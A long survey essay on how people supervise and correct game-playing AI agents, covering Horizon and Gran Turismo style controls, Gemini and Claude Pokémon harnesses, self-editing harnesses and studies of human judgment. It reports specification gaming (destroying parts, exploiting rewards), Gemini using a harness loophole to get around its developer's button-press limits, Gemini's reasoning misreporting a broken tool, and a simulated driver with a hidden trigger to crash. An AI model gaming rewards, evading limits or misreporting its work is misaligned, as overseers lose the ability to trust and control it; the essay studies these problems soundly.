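A negative weight for saving tyres rewarded the agent for wearing them out, so it slid sideways through corners. Another version had one setting for how much room to leave cars ahead and behind, and another for cars to the side. With a smaller gap to the side, it overtook more often and defended its position better, but had more collisions. In a race against people, those collisions would also affect the other drivers.

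### Specialists did not always do better

An agent that learns 20 styles might be worse at each style than an agent that learns only that one. To test this, Capobianco and colleagues picked five styles with relatively low win rates or style scores and trained a separate agent for each.

| Style | Style score, one policy | Style score, specialist | Fights won, one policy | Fights won, specialist |
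|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

For the spear, traps and the Boltblaster, the specialist won three percentage points more often than the shared policy. The shock specialist followed its style more closely but lost far more fights. The canister specialist followed its style less closely and also won less often. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helped the shared policy explore the game and represent it better, which sometimes outweighed the benefit of specialising.

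The gains from specialising therefore look small, and the extra training time could be large. If each specialist needed the same three days of training, 20 of them would take 60 days on the same hardware. But the test included only five styles, and a developer who needed just one or two might still prefer specialists.

### Harder fights and new combinations

In training, the agent always fought one enemy at a time. It won 88% to 95% of its fights against three machines it had not met in training. One of them could fly, which none of the training machines could do.

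The agent did much worse against two strong enemies at once. It beat one Thunderjaw 75% of the time but a pair only 23% of the time. If fighting a pair were no harder than two separate fights, it would have won about 56% (0.75² ≈ 0.56). Its win rate also fell from 93% against one Specter Prime to 33% against two. The game never pits Aloy against such pairs, so this was a deliberately severe test.

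The style score fell much less, from 0.77 against one Thunderjaw to 0.69 against two. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent followed instructions might not realise how badly it was doing. Changing its style might not help, because it had never practised fighting two enemies in any style.

Combinations of styles worked better, although the agent had rarely practised them. Capobianco and colleagues requested a weapon or trap together with an elemental effect it could produce. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the agent did more damage with the requested weapon or trap than with any other. The requested effect ranked first in 12 combinations and second in the rest.

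### Blowing the parts off

The machines in Horizon carry weapons, shields and canisters that Aloy can knock off. When the researchers asked for part removal, the agent removed about twice as many parts as it did in other styles. But the reward counted both detached and destroyed parts as removed. The agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often removed several parts at once.

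This is a small case of specification gaming, and the style setting can't correct it. If a player wanted an intact canister, raising the weight would cause more explosions, and lowering it would mean fewer parts were removed. Adding a negative weight for the Skykiller might help, but the researchers did not report trying this, and the agent could find another way to destroy the parts. A lasting fix would be to reward only detached parts and retrain the agent.

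The same rewards may explain some strange behaviour against weak machines. The Burrower, the weakest, has 95 points of health, while a strong machine has thousands. In 57 of 1,140 fights with a Burrower, the agent was still fighting at the 20-minute limit. Capobianco and colleagues believe that removing a part was worth so much more than defeating the machine that the agent chased it around looking for the perfect shot. A person watching would have noticed this long before the limit and could have switched to another style to end the fight.

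### Styles that nobody has rewarded

A supervisor can choose only among the styles that someone included in training. If a player wants Aloy to protect a companion and none of the 18 rewards covers that, no combination of weights is likely to produce it. Writing a reward for a style is also difficult, as the example of explosive part removal shows.

Recordings of human play can replace some of this work. In *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), a developer writes the reward for the task, but the rewards for playing styles come from recordings. For each style, a network learns to tell the agent's moves from those of a person playing in that style. The agent gets a higher reward when the network mistakes its moves for the person's. A setting controls how much each style counts.

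A developer can also have a language model write the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, start from a typed request, such as a demand to win races while showing good sportsmanship. Their system then works in rounds:

1. A language model writes several reward functions as computer code.
2. A program drops those that agree least with judgments from earlier rounds.
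3. A new agent trains on each remaining reward.
4. A model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs and picks the best.
5. A person watches that agent and writes comments for the next round.

In the second step, each reward gets the score

(agreements − disagreements) / number of earlier judgments

so a reward that agrees with eight out of ten judgments scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. This saves the cost of training agents on unpromising rewards.

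The system produced racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, as well as new kinds of driving. The person had to watch only one agent per round, although that person was one of the researchers. But fully training a GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each round used a fifth of that training, so a comment might take roughly two days to affect the agent's driving.

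GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) suggests that such research could revive B-Spec, a Gran Turismo mode in which players manage an AI driver, with typed instructions in place of crude sliders. During a race, the game would have no time to train a new agent, so it would have to match the player's instruction to a style the agent had already learned.

Nobody has yet shown how well people can use these controls. Capobianco and colleagues call their agents "coachable", but they report no tests with human coaches. A script set every style in their Horizon experiments, including the sequence of switches in their example fight with a Thunderjaw. A human coach would have to notice that the current style was failing and know which other style would work better against that machine.

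## Changing the agent's prompt and tools: Gemini Plays Pokémon

A style setting works only if a developer has trained the agent to respond to it. An agent built on a language model can also respond to text and software that its developer has just written, because the model receives its instructions again at every turn. When such an agent gets stuck, its developer can therefore rewrite this text and software, called the harness, without changing the model or taking the controls.

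Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, did this in public. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), he began a livestream called Gemini Plays Pokémon on March 28, 2025, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. In the game, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, wins eight badges, and finally has to beat four expert trainers, the Elite Four, and then the Champion. Little happens until the player presses a button, so a watcher has time to think.

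### From a screenshot to a button press

Zhang describes how the agent plays on the project's own page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025):

1. A program takes a screenshot and reads data such as the player's position and team from the game's memory.
2. It draws a grid over the screenshot and sends everything to Gemini.
3. Gemini chooses a button itself or calls a helper agent.
4. The program presses the button, waits for the game to update and starts again.

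Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, divide a harness into four parts that someone can edit separately.

| Part | What it does | Example from Pokémon Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gives the model its instructions at every step | Advice against planning routes across several floors |
| Helper agents | Handle one kind of problem | The Pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini that plans routes |
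| Skills | Provide routines the model can reuse | A command that presses buttons |
| Memory | Keeps information from earlier in the game | A summary of the last 100 actions |

Much of Zhang's harness made up for Gemini's poor vision. Gemini could rarely make sense of the raw picture, so a program turned the game's data into text, including a map that filled in as the agent explored. During one stretch of play, Zhang removed the pictures, and Gemini played about as well without them. Viewers watched the screen, but Gemini mostly read text, so anyone trying to explain a mistake had to check the text too.

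The Pathfinder often used *breadth-first search*, which lists every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The Pathfinder did this by reasoning, without running a program. It found routes of up to 50 moves, and in an extreme case 150.

About every 100 actions, the harness replaced the detailed record of play with a summary. Every 1,000 turns it also condensed the summaries, according to a description reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). This saved money and seemed to improve play. When the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

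### General improvements, but no walkthroughs

Zhang would not give Gemini a walkthrough or direct instructions for particular places, but he allowed himself to improve its general reasoning and decision-making. For example, he advised it against planning routes between floors because he had noticed that it made things up when it did. He admits to one exception, when he told Gemini that a bug in Pokémon Blue forces the player to talk to one enemy twice to get an item called the Lift Key.

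There may have been another exception. Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, reports that when Gemini was lost in an enemy hideout, Zhang told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, but it left the floor anyway. Gemini later solved the maze with the Pathfinder, a tool Zhang added on April 14.

Gemini finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Zhang had been changing the harness throughout, so it wasn't clear whether Gemini could play the whole game with the final version. He started a second run with a fixed harness, and said he would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would improve the harness and restart the run. Gemini finished the second run without his help in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first.

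The corrections had therefore lasted, at least in the same game. How much time they saved is less certain, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luck also affects how long a run takes. Bradshaw notes that Claude, Anthropic's model, took very different amounts of time to leave the same cave on different attempts, and estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs.

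### When a better tool plays the game

Zhang's rule limits what he can tell the agent, but a tool can take over the playing without giving the agent any information. If an agent is lost in a maze, a developer could write "the exit is in the top left corner", which gives away the answer to that maze only. The developer could instead supply a program that works out the route and presses the buttons in every maze, but then the agent would no longer be solving any of them. It is therefore worth asking both whether an edit gives away an answer and whether the agent still works out the moves.

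| Edit | Does it give away an answer? | Who works out the moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Key hint | Yes | Gemini |
| Advice about planning between floors | No | Gemini |
| Text map of explored areas | No | Gemini |
| Pathfinder | No | A second copy of Gemini |
| Boulder puzzle helper | It explains how one kind of puzzle works | A second copy of Gemini |
| Conventional route-finding program | No | The program |

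The Pathfinder is a borderline case. One reader of Bradshaw's article argued that it gave Gemini a large advantage over Claude, whose navigation tool could reach only squares on the screen. Claude had to find its own way around walls, while the Pathfinder could plan a route across a whole explored map. But a copy of the same model chose the route, so if the agent is the model together with its harness, it was still choosing its own moves.

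Zhang added the boulder helper for the puzzles in one cave, Victory Road, which makes it look more like a hint. But it was general enough to work on other puzzles too. Gemini also used it in the Seafoam Islands, an optional area that it bypassed in the first run and visited in the second.

The timing of an edit also matters. Zhang wrote the Pathfinder in general terms, but he added it when Gemini was stuck in a particular maze. A developer who kept doing this could get an agent through an entire game, one obstacle at a time, without giving a hint. A second run with a fixed harness partly answers this objection. Using the same harness in a different game would be a better test.

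Bradshaw's main criticism is that too much help turns a test of the model into a test of the harness. Zhang largely agrees. He asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, and when asked why Gemini was doing better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." But he denies that the help is cheating. He defends the map, for example, by arguing that people build mental maps as they play and language models could not yet do so. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* described the result as the work of a well-coordinated model, not of general intelligence.

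The criticism is serious for anyone comparing models, but it matters less for supervision, where the aim is to find out what a developer and an agent can achieve together.

Even a simple edit can be hard to classify. In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous developer who ran three models on Pokémon Red gave them a tool for writing permanent labels on the map. The models used it properly only after the developer instructed them in the prompt to label every door they went through. The developer asked readers whether this was fair. Advice to explore mazes by "depth-first search", a standard programming method, helped Claude in a forest, although Claude lost confidence just before the exit. Marking impassable squares in red did little, as the models still tried to walk through them.

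### Claude Plays Pokémon

Zhang got the idea from Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, who said he had tried not to over-engineer its harness. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), which Bradshaw edited, the harness gave Claude more help at first, but Hershey has since removed a second model that criticised Claude's play, along with some general advice and hints about reading the screen.

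With this limited help, Claude could be stuck for weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in an office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor that it needed. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion because it could not keep track of which switches opened which barriers. Viewers repeatedly called for the developer to step in, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026), but Claude eventually got past both obstacles by itself. A supervisor can therefore learn what the agent is capable of by waiting, but this may take a very long time.

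Opus 4.5 later reached Victory Road but was still stuck there when Hershey restarted the game with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps, then was also stuck there for months. It had to push boulders onto switches, which it usually failed to recognise. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools to zoom in on part of the screen and to save screenshots. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, but it could recognise the switches without zooming in, so the new model probably mattered more than the zoom tool. It could also enter more button presses per step than earlier versions, which makes step counts hard to compare across versions.

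Gemini had finished Blue about two months earlier with a harness comparable to Claude's. Gemini no longer had the map or Zhang's helper agents, though it could write its own route-finding programs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten a later game, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone. Some parts of a harness therefore become unnecessary as models improve.

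The blogger qingze independently tested the start of FireRed in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Fable 5 had only screenshots, a command for pressing buttons, and its own notes and summaries. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The prompt told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but its reasoning shows that it did. At turn 78, for example, it wrote that its rival was about to choose a creature called Charmander.

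A similar instruction in Zhang's prompt for Pokémon Crystal may have had too strong an effect. Readers quote his account in *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a discussion started by the user alphabetting. Gemini struggled with a switch puzzle during play, but usually gave the right solution when Zhang asked about it separately. A developer can add such an instruction in seconds, but has to watch the agent play to learn how the instruction affects it.

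### Three games in eight months

Zhang's project went on to finish two more games.

| Game | Finished | Who wrote the helper agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Blue | May 2025 | Zhang | Finished again later with a fixed harness |
| Yellow Legacy, hard mode | August 2025 | Mostly Gemini | Beat the Champion on the fourth attempt |
| Pokémon Crystal | November 2025 | Mostly Gemini | Lost no battles in the final part of the game |

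Before these wins, a small neural network had beaten Pokémon Red in February 2025, but its developers had written many special rewards, such as extra points for exploring particular areas. Karten and colleagues describe Gemini Plays Pokémon as the first AI system to complete several Pokémon games.

From Yellow Legacy onwards, Zhang removed his own helper agents and gave Gemini general tools for creating helpers, running code and keeping notes. Gemini then did much of the editing itself. To beat the Elite Four, it repeatedly rewrote its battle helper's prompt. The prompt grew and shrank, and the helper eventually became a master agent that called on several narrower checks. Gemini kept changing the harness throughout the game, mostly the same few parts for navigation and battles.

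Gemini also found a loophole in a setting that let its tools press buttons automatically, and used it to build a general tool for entering long button sequences. The tool was useful, but it shows that an agent with access to its own harness can get around the developer's limits, so a supervisor has to check the agent's edits as well as its play.

In Crystal, Zhang ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

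### Stuck in a menu for three and a half hours

On August 29, 2025, Gemini wanted to reach the Power Plant in Yellow Legacy. It decided to use Fly, a move that takes the player directly to a chosen town, but the Power Plant isn't one of the possible destinations. Karten and colleagues reconstruct what happened next:

1. Gemini kept overshooting its choice in a menu, so it deleted an old menu tool and wrote a new one.
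2. It added a note to its memory telling itself to trust the new tool.
3. To run the tool, it had to put the word "tool" in the list of buttons to press. It put "Down" there instead.
4. The harness pressed Down and never ran the tool. Gemini took this as the tool's advice and sent the same command again, 842 times in all.

Gemini spent 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, in this loop. It finally noticed that the menu had returned to the town where it started, concluded that it could not fly to the Power Plant, and walked.

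A viewer who knew the game could have spotted the mistake as soon as Gemini opened the menu. A viewer who didn't know the game and looked in only once an hour would still have noticed that nothing was changing. The exact cause was visible only in the commands. Gemini's written reasoning was the least helpful place to look, because Gemini described the tool as working there, even though it also wrote a self-assessment in which it warned against confirmation bias and untested assumptions.

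Telling the agent "You can't fly to the Power Plant" would have ended the loop, but this would have been a hint, useful only once. An error message that appears whenever the agent names a tool without running it would have followed Zhang's rule and could have prevented the same mistake with other tools. qingze also added a rule that notes are only guesses, because in an earlier test a small model wrote that all movement directions failed, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

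Gemini usually built new tools within 50 to 200 turns of meeting an obstacle, and stopped building them after about 500. At 12.6 seconds per turn, the pace of the Power Plant loop, 200 turns take about 42 minutes. A supervisor who wants to let the agent try first could use that time as a rough guide to when it needs help.

### 16,403 turns before the Fog Badge

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed most at a lighthouse in Crystal that the player has to climb. Some floors have pits, and the player has to fall through one to get to the top. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits as dangerous until it ran out of safer ideas, then stepped into one and went on to clear the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept cycling through wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the Fog Badge, although that count may include turns outside the lighthouse. At the Power Plant pace, that many turns would take about 57 hours.

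This problem is harder to spot than the menu loop because an agent walking around a tower looks as if it is exploring. A watcher would have to notice what it never tried. The correction is also harder to write. "Step into the pit" would be a hint, while "test your assumptions when you are stuck" would follow the rule but might have no effect, as the self-assessment in the menu loop suggests. Both models had the same harness, so the difference came from the model.

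### A critic every 25 turns

Zhang could not watch every turn, so the harness for Pokémon Blue included an automated critic called Guidance Gemini. Every 25 turns, this second copy of Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions, pointed out mistakes such as made-up facts, and suggested what to do next. At 12.6 seconds per turn, a review would come roughly every five minutes.

The critic could only add advice for the main model to read; it could not stop a move, as the blockers in the Atari experiments could. Its suggestions included a "walkthrough", which it wrote from the model's own memory, so this does not seem to have broken Zhang's rule. Zhang had considered and rejected an outside guide. Gemini Plays Pokémon warns that the critic's advice was often wrong or incomplete.

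The critic also shared the player's weaknesses, since it was the same model reading much of the same text. *Research Notes* describes a similar critic that was sometimes very good at breaking loops. Occasionally it repeated something the player had made up as fact, which made the mistake harder to correct. Its developer thought it helped more than it hurt, but did not measure the effect. A sufficiently capable model can finish Red without a critic, as Claude later did.

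### Replacing the person who edits the harness

A critic gives advice, but the developer still has to change the tools. In Continual Harness, which Karten and colleagues published in May 2026, a model does this too. The agent starts with screenshots, a text map of the visible area, buttons and a general prompt. At regular intervals, a *Refiner* reads the recent play and looks for problems such as loops, failed tool calls and goals on which the agent is making no progress. It then makes four sets of edits:

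1. It rewrites the prompt to address the problems.
2. It creates, changes or deletes helper agents.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs broken code.
4. It adds missing facts to the memory and updates old ones.

The agent uses the new harness from its next step, without restarting the game. The Refiner and the agent are the same model, so the quality of the edits depends on the model whose play they are meant to improve.

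Karten and colleagues tested this on Pokémon Red and Emerald, using milestones from the PokéAgent Challenge, a benchmark for game-playing agents. The Emerald test has 31 milestones and ends at the third of the game's eight gyms, so a run can reach 100% without finishing the game. The table compares median results from 24-hour runs with a minimal harness, which nobody edits, and with Continual Harness. Costs are for using the model.

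| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100% of milestones, $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42, in the best version |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, at a similar or higher cost |

With Pro, the edits mainly cut the cost, by about 40%. Results with Flash varied widely, and the best version started with a harness from an earlier run. With Flash-Lite, the edits made the agent worse. A weak model seems to write poor tools, use them badly, or both, so it benefits least from this method.

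Karten and colleagues also compared both harnesses with a hand-built expert harness, which included a route-finding program, a damage calculator, a chart of which attacks work best against which creatures, and a list of objectives. Continual Harness closed more than half of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert harnesses. Most of the remaining gap came from gyms, which involve a lot of dialogue, and from battles that need planning over several turns.

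The Refiner was much better at improving navigation than battle strategy. At first, the agent's best navigation skills produced routes nearly 50% longer than necessary, but the excess soon fell below 10%. A shorter route brings the next milestone closer almost immediately, so the benefit of a good edit is easy to detect, while it is harder to tell whether a change in battle strategy helped. The agent never used most of the skills that it or the Refiner wrote.

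To test whether the edits lasted, Karten and colleagues loaded the finished harness into new runs. In Emerald, the agents kept using the helpers they had inherited. In Red, when the Refiner could keep editing, they mostly switched to new ones that worked less well. The paper's accounts of these Red runs conflict. According to the main text, they were more efficient than starting from scratch at every milestone, but according to the appendix, they fell behind even the minimal harness.

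The researchers also used Continual Harness to train the model itself. An open model, Gemma-4, played Red for 256 steps at a time. A stronger Gemini model then supplied better actions for the stretches where Gemma-4 had played poorly, and Gemma-4 trained on them before continuing from the same point. This resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. Gemma-4 made no progress before training, but gradually advanced through the game in five of the training runs.

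Continual Harness saves the hours Zhang spent watching the agent, but nobody enforces his rule against walkthroughs. Its Refiner starts without a guide to the game, but the models were trained on a lot of text about Pokémon, as Fable 5's prediction about Charmander shows. The Refiner could therefore write a memorized solution into the prompt as if it were a general improvement. A game absent from the model's training data would be a stricter test of whether it can correct an agent based on gameplay alone.

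## How well people watch and judge playing agents

Every correction depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, or knowing which of two agents plays better. Most experiments on these corrections measured the agents without testing the person's judgment. A smaller body of research studies how people choose between bots, find faults in a replay and rate a bot as a partner. The best-known evidence on watching for long periods comes from other kinds of automation.

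### Choosing a Pac-Man agent from five clips

A person who has to choose a bot rarely has time to watch whole games, and long stretches of a game may be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that picks out a few clips instead. It looks for situations in which the choice of action matters most. The importance of a situation s is

I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − lowest Q(s,a)

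where Q(s,a) is the agent's own estimate of the return from each action. These invented values for Pac-Man show how it works:

| Situation | Up | Down | Left | Right | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | Wall | Wall | 310 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Corridor, ghost on the right | Wall | Wall | 300 | 20 | 280 | 280 |
| Crossroads, ghost on the right | 300 | 295 | 290 | 20 | 280 | 5 |

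The program would skip the empty corridor and treat the two ghost scenes as equally important. But at the crossroads the agent has three good ways out, so you can't tell much about its skill from its choice. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure works less well in games with many actions, where the worst action is often one no agent would consider. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is only 5 at the crossroads.

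Both measures rely on the agent's own estimates, which is a bigger problem for someone looking for mistakes. The maze agent that mistook lava for floor valued going right at 0.9, bumping into the wall and then going right at 0.81, and going down at 0.73. The importance of the junction was therefore only 0.9 − 0.73 = 0.17. With correct values, it would have been more than 200. The summary could therefore leave out the moment the agent walks into the lava. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents to reduce this problem.

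The test of the method used three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The program ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 consecutive game states. Without seeing the scores, forty people recruited online compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice.

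The same people also judged the agents from randomly chosen clips and from the first five clips of play, which are roughly what someone would see by watching from the start until they ran out of time. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with the important moments as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with the random ones. If people were right half the time, multiplying the odds by 12 would raise that to 92%, and multiplying them by 2.4 would raise it to about 70%.

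The opening clips misled participants most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early, and participants thought these would end its game. A supervisor who judges an agent by its first few minutes could reject a strong one for the same reason.

In a second experiment, 48 people also saw summaries from a version of the program that avoids repetition. In this version, a new moment can replace only the most similar clip already chosen, so five nearly identical ghost chases can't fill the summary. This helped people tell the two weaker agents apart. They often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. One vivid clip can apparently decide a person's choice, which is risky if it shows a rare event. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries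 also show how often each situation occurs.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the second experiment, they made better choices after seeing important moments than after seeing random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

These participants only had to identify the agent with the higher score. But someone choosing a teammate or a playing style needs to know what the agent tends to do, and even its developers can find this hard to discover. The Pac-Man agents in the 2022 paper preferred different things, such as ordinary pills or ghosts. The researchers couldn't determine these preferences from the size of each reward, so they studied several full games to work them out.

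A supervisor may also suspect a particular fault that a fixed summary doesn't show. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool that lets people query an agent's behaviour. The researchers tested it on simulated drivers with hidden faults. One drove normally until a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane below another car, and then tried to hit other cars. Someone watching ordinary driving might wait a long time to see this.

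### Finding faults in a StarCraft II agent

A supervisor can know that an agent is weak without knowing what to correct. To help people work this out, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted the after-action review, a debriefing that the US Army devised to assess its soldiers' decisions. A facilitator explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the assessor then records what the agent did, why, and what to learn from it.

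Participants in the early studies reported that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, but those studies had no comparison group. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) added one. The study recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. They all watched an agent lose a custom StarCraft II game in which two sides buy troops that march down two lanes and fight automatically.

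The replay paused at two decisions, and participants spent 10 to 40 minutes looking for problems at each. Everyone saw the same diagram of the agent's reasoning, which showed five of the moves the agent had considered, what it predicted would happen after each, and its estimated chance of winning. The 33 people using the procedure wrote down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other 32 wrote down only what the agent had done and could search the diagram in any order.

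The researchers knew of ten faults in the diagrams. In one, the agent expected to face two units of a certain type, although the enemy's only suitable building could produce just one per round.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 18% | 12% |

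The percentages include partial credit for incomplete answers. The average share of faults found was about three times as high with the procedure. Khanna and colleagues write that it made people almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The improvement is large, but people using the procedure still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had exaggerated some of them after trial participants rarely noticed the originals. The two-hour sessions were probably too short to find everything. The group using the procedure also spent longer on the task, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra time.

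Developers would also have to spend time checking false alarms. If each report took ten minutes to check, one person's 13 reports would take more than two hours and lead to about two real faults. The researchers had encouraged participants to report anything that looked like a problem, so stricter instructions might reduce false alarms, though perhaps also the number of faults found.

Some participants named the problems they found after concepts from the game or from AI, such as "nexus health" or "bad prediction". Those who did this more often tended to find more problems than those who used labels like "problem2". The labels may have helped them see patterns, or people who already understood the diagram may have written better labels.

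The faults in this study were wrong predictions inside the agent, which participants could see only because of the diagram. Someone who buys a game with a bot sees only the bot's moves. The results therefore apply more directly to a developer reviewing an agent than to a player correcting one.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool for people who play alongside an agent. The tool replays both points of view side by side and lets the player ask a language model about the game's log. In the paper's example, the agent keeps chopping wood after the player has enough to build a house, and the player asks which stage of its plan the agent was in. The question has a definite answer because this agent follows a decision tree, but a neural network may have no such stage to look up.

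Assigning blame is harder still when there are several agents and the results come late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports biased judgments about blame in a game where an AI suggested moves to people. But its standard for good play was the AI's own learned strategy, which nobody had proved to be the best, so some supposed errors may have been reasonable moves.

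### The Hanabi partner that people disliked

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five piles of cards in order. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. A perfect game scores 25. Each hint reveals little, so players have to work out why their partner chose it.

In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two bots, without saying which was which (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). SmartBot followed rules written by a person. Other-Play had learned the game through reinforcement learning designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

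Scores did not differ significantly between the two bots, SmartBot and Other-Play. Afterwards, participants compared the bots on eight questions and favoured SmartBot on all but the one about which bot demanded more mental effort. They trusted SmartBot more and thought it was the better player. Other-Play sometimes seemed easy to play with only because people had given up on cooperating with it. One participant complained that Other-Play threw away cards after receiving hints about them.

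Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had done much better with Other-Play. Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experts rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner plays in an unfamiliar way.

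With only 29 people, the study could have missed a real difference in scores. People may also have had good reason to dislike Other-Play, since a predictable partner is easier to cooperate with. A predictable agent should also be easier to supervise, because its errors stand out. But a supervisor who takes their own comfort with an agent as a sign of its skill might replace the stronger player. If people rated such an agent during training, as they did in GUIDE, they might also push it towards familiar play even when other play would be better.

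*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tested a wider range of bots with 241 people. A bot's score only weakly predicted how much people liked it. Some of the learned bots were among the most popular, so the dislike in 2021 seems to have been a reaction to Other-Play in particular rather than to learned partners in general.

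Hanabi is still a common test of how people see AI partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games each with another person, a rule-based bot and a learned bot, to help develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Because Hanabi players are teammates with their own cards to manage, their ratings show what a bot is like to play with, and may not show how well someone watching from the outside could spot its mistakes.

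### Watching for hours

People who supervise industrial plants face a similar task. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can add to the operator's problems. The machine handles the routine work, and the person has to watch for rare faults. Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little is happening.

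Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it before taking over. An operator who has only been half watching may have to take over without that preparation.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes recommendations. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. The researchers thought awareness was lower most likely because people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. How much control people kept made a large difference.

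This suggests giving the supervisor something to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer, partly to keep the person involved. Research on whether dividing the task this way helps has had mixed results.

The problem of rare faults probably carries over to games, because a better agent gives its supervisor less to do. At the rates Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, a person would see a new agent attempt a catastrophe about every two minutes. Once the agent had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, the attempts would be about 22 hours apart. A supervisor might stay alert while watching the new agent, but if the half-hour limit applies, they would probably not be paying attention when the trained agent made a mistake.

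Games also differ from control rooms in ways that could matter. A game is usually more eventful than a row of dials, so it might hold a person's attention longer, but it could also distract them from the event they are waiting for. A developer can often pause the game, which an operator can't do with a chemical reaction. The evidence on slow recovery is about people who have to take over the work. A supervisor who only vetoes moves doesn't need to be ready to play but still needs to know what is going on. Choosing a good instruction probably takes almost as much awareness as playing.

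The studies of clips, replays and Hanabi can't show the net effect of these differences, because their participants watched short clips, examined paused games or played the game themselves. A direct test for games would insert known mistakes at random points in a long recording of good play and count how many of them viewers caught in each half hour.

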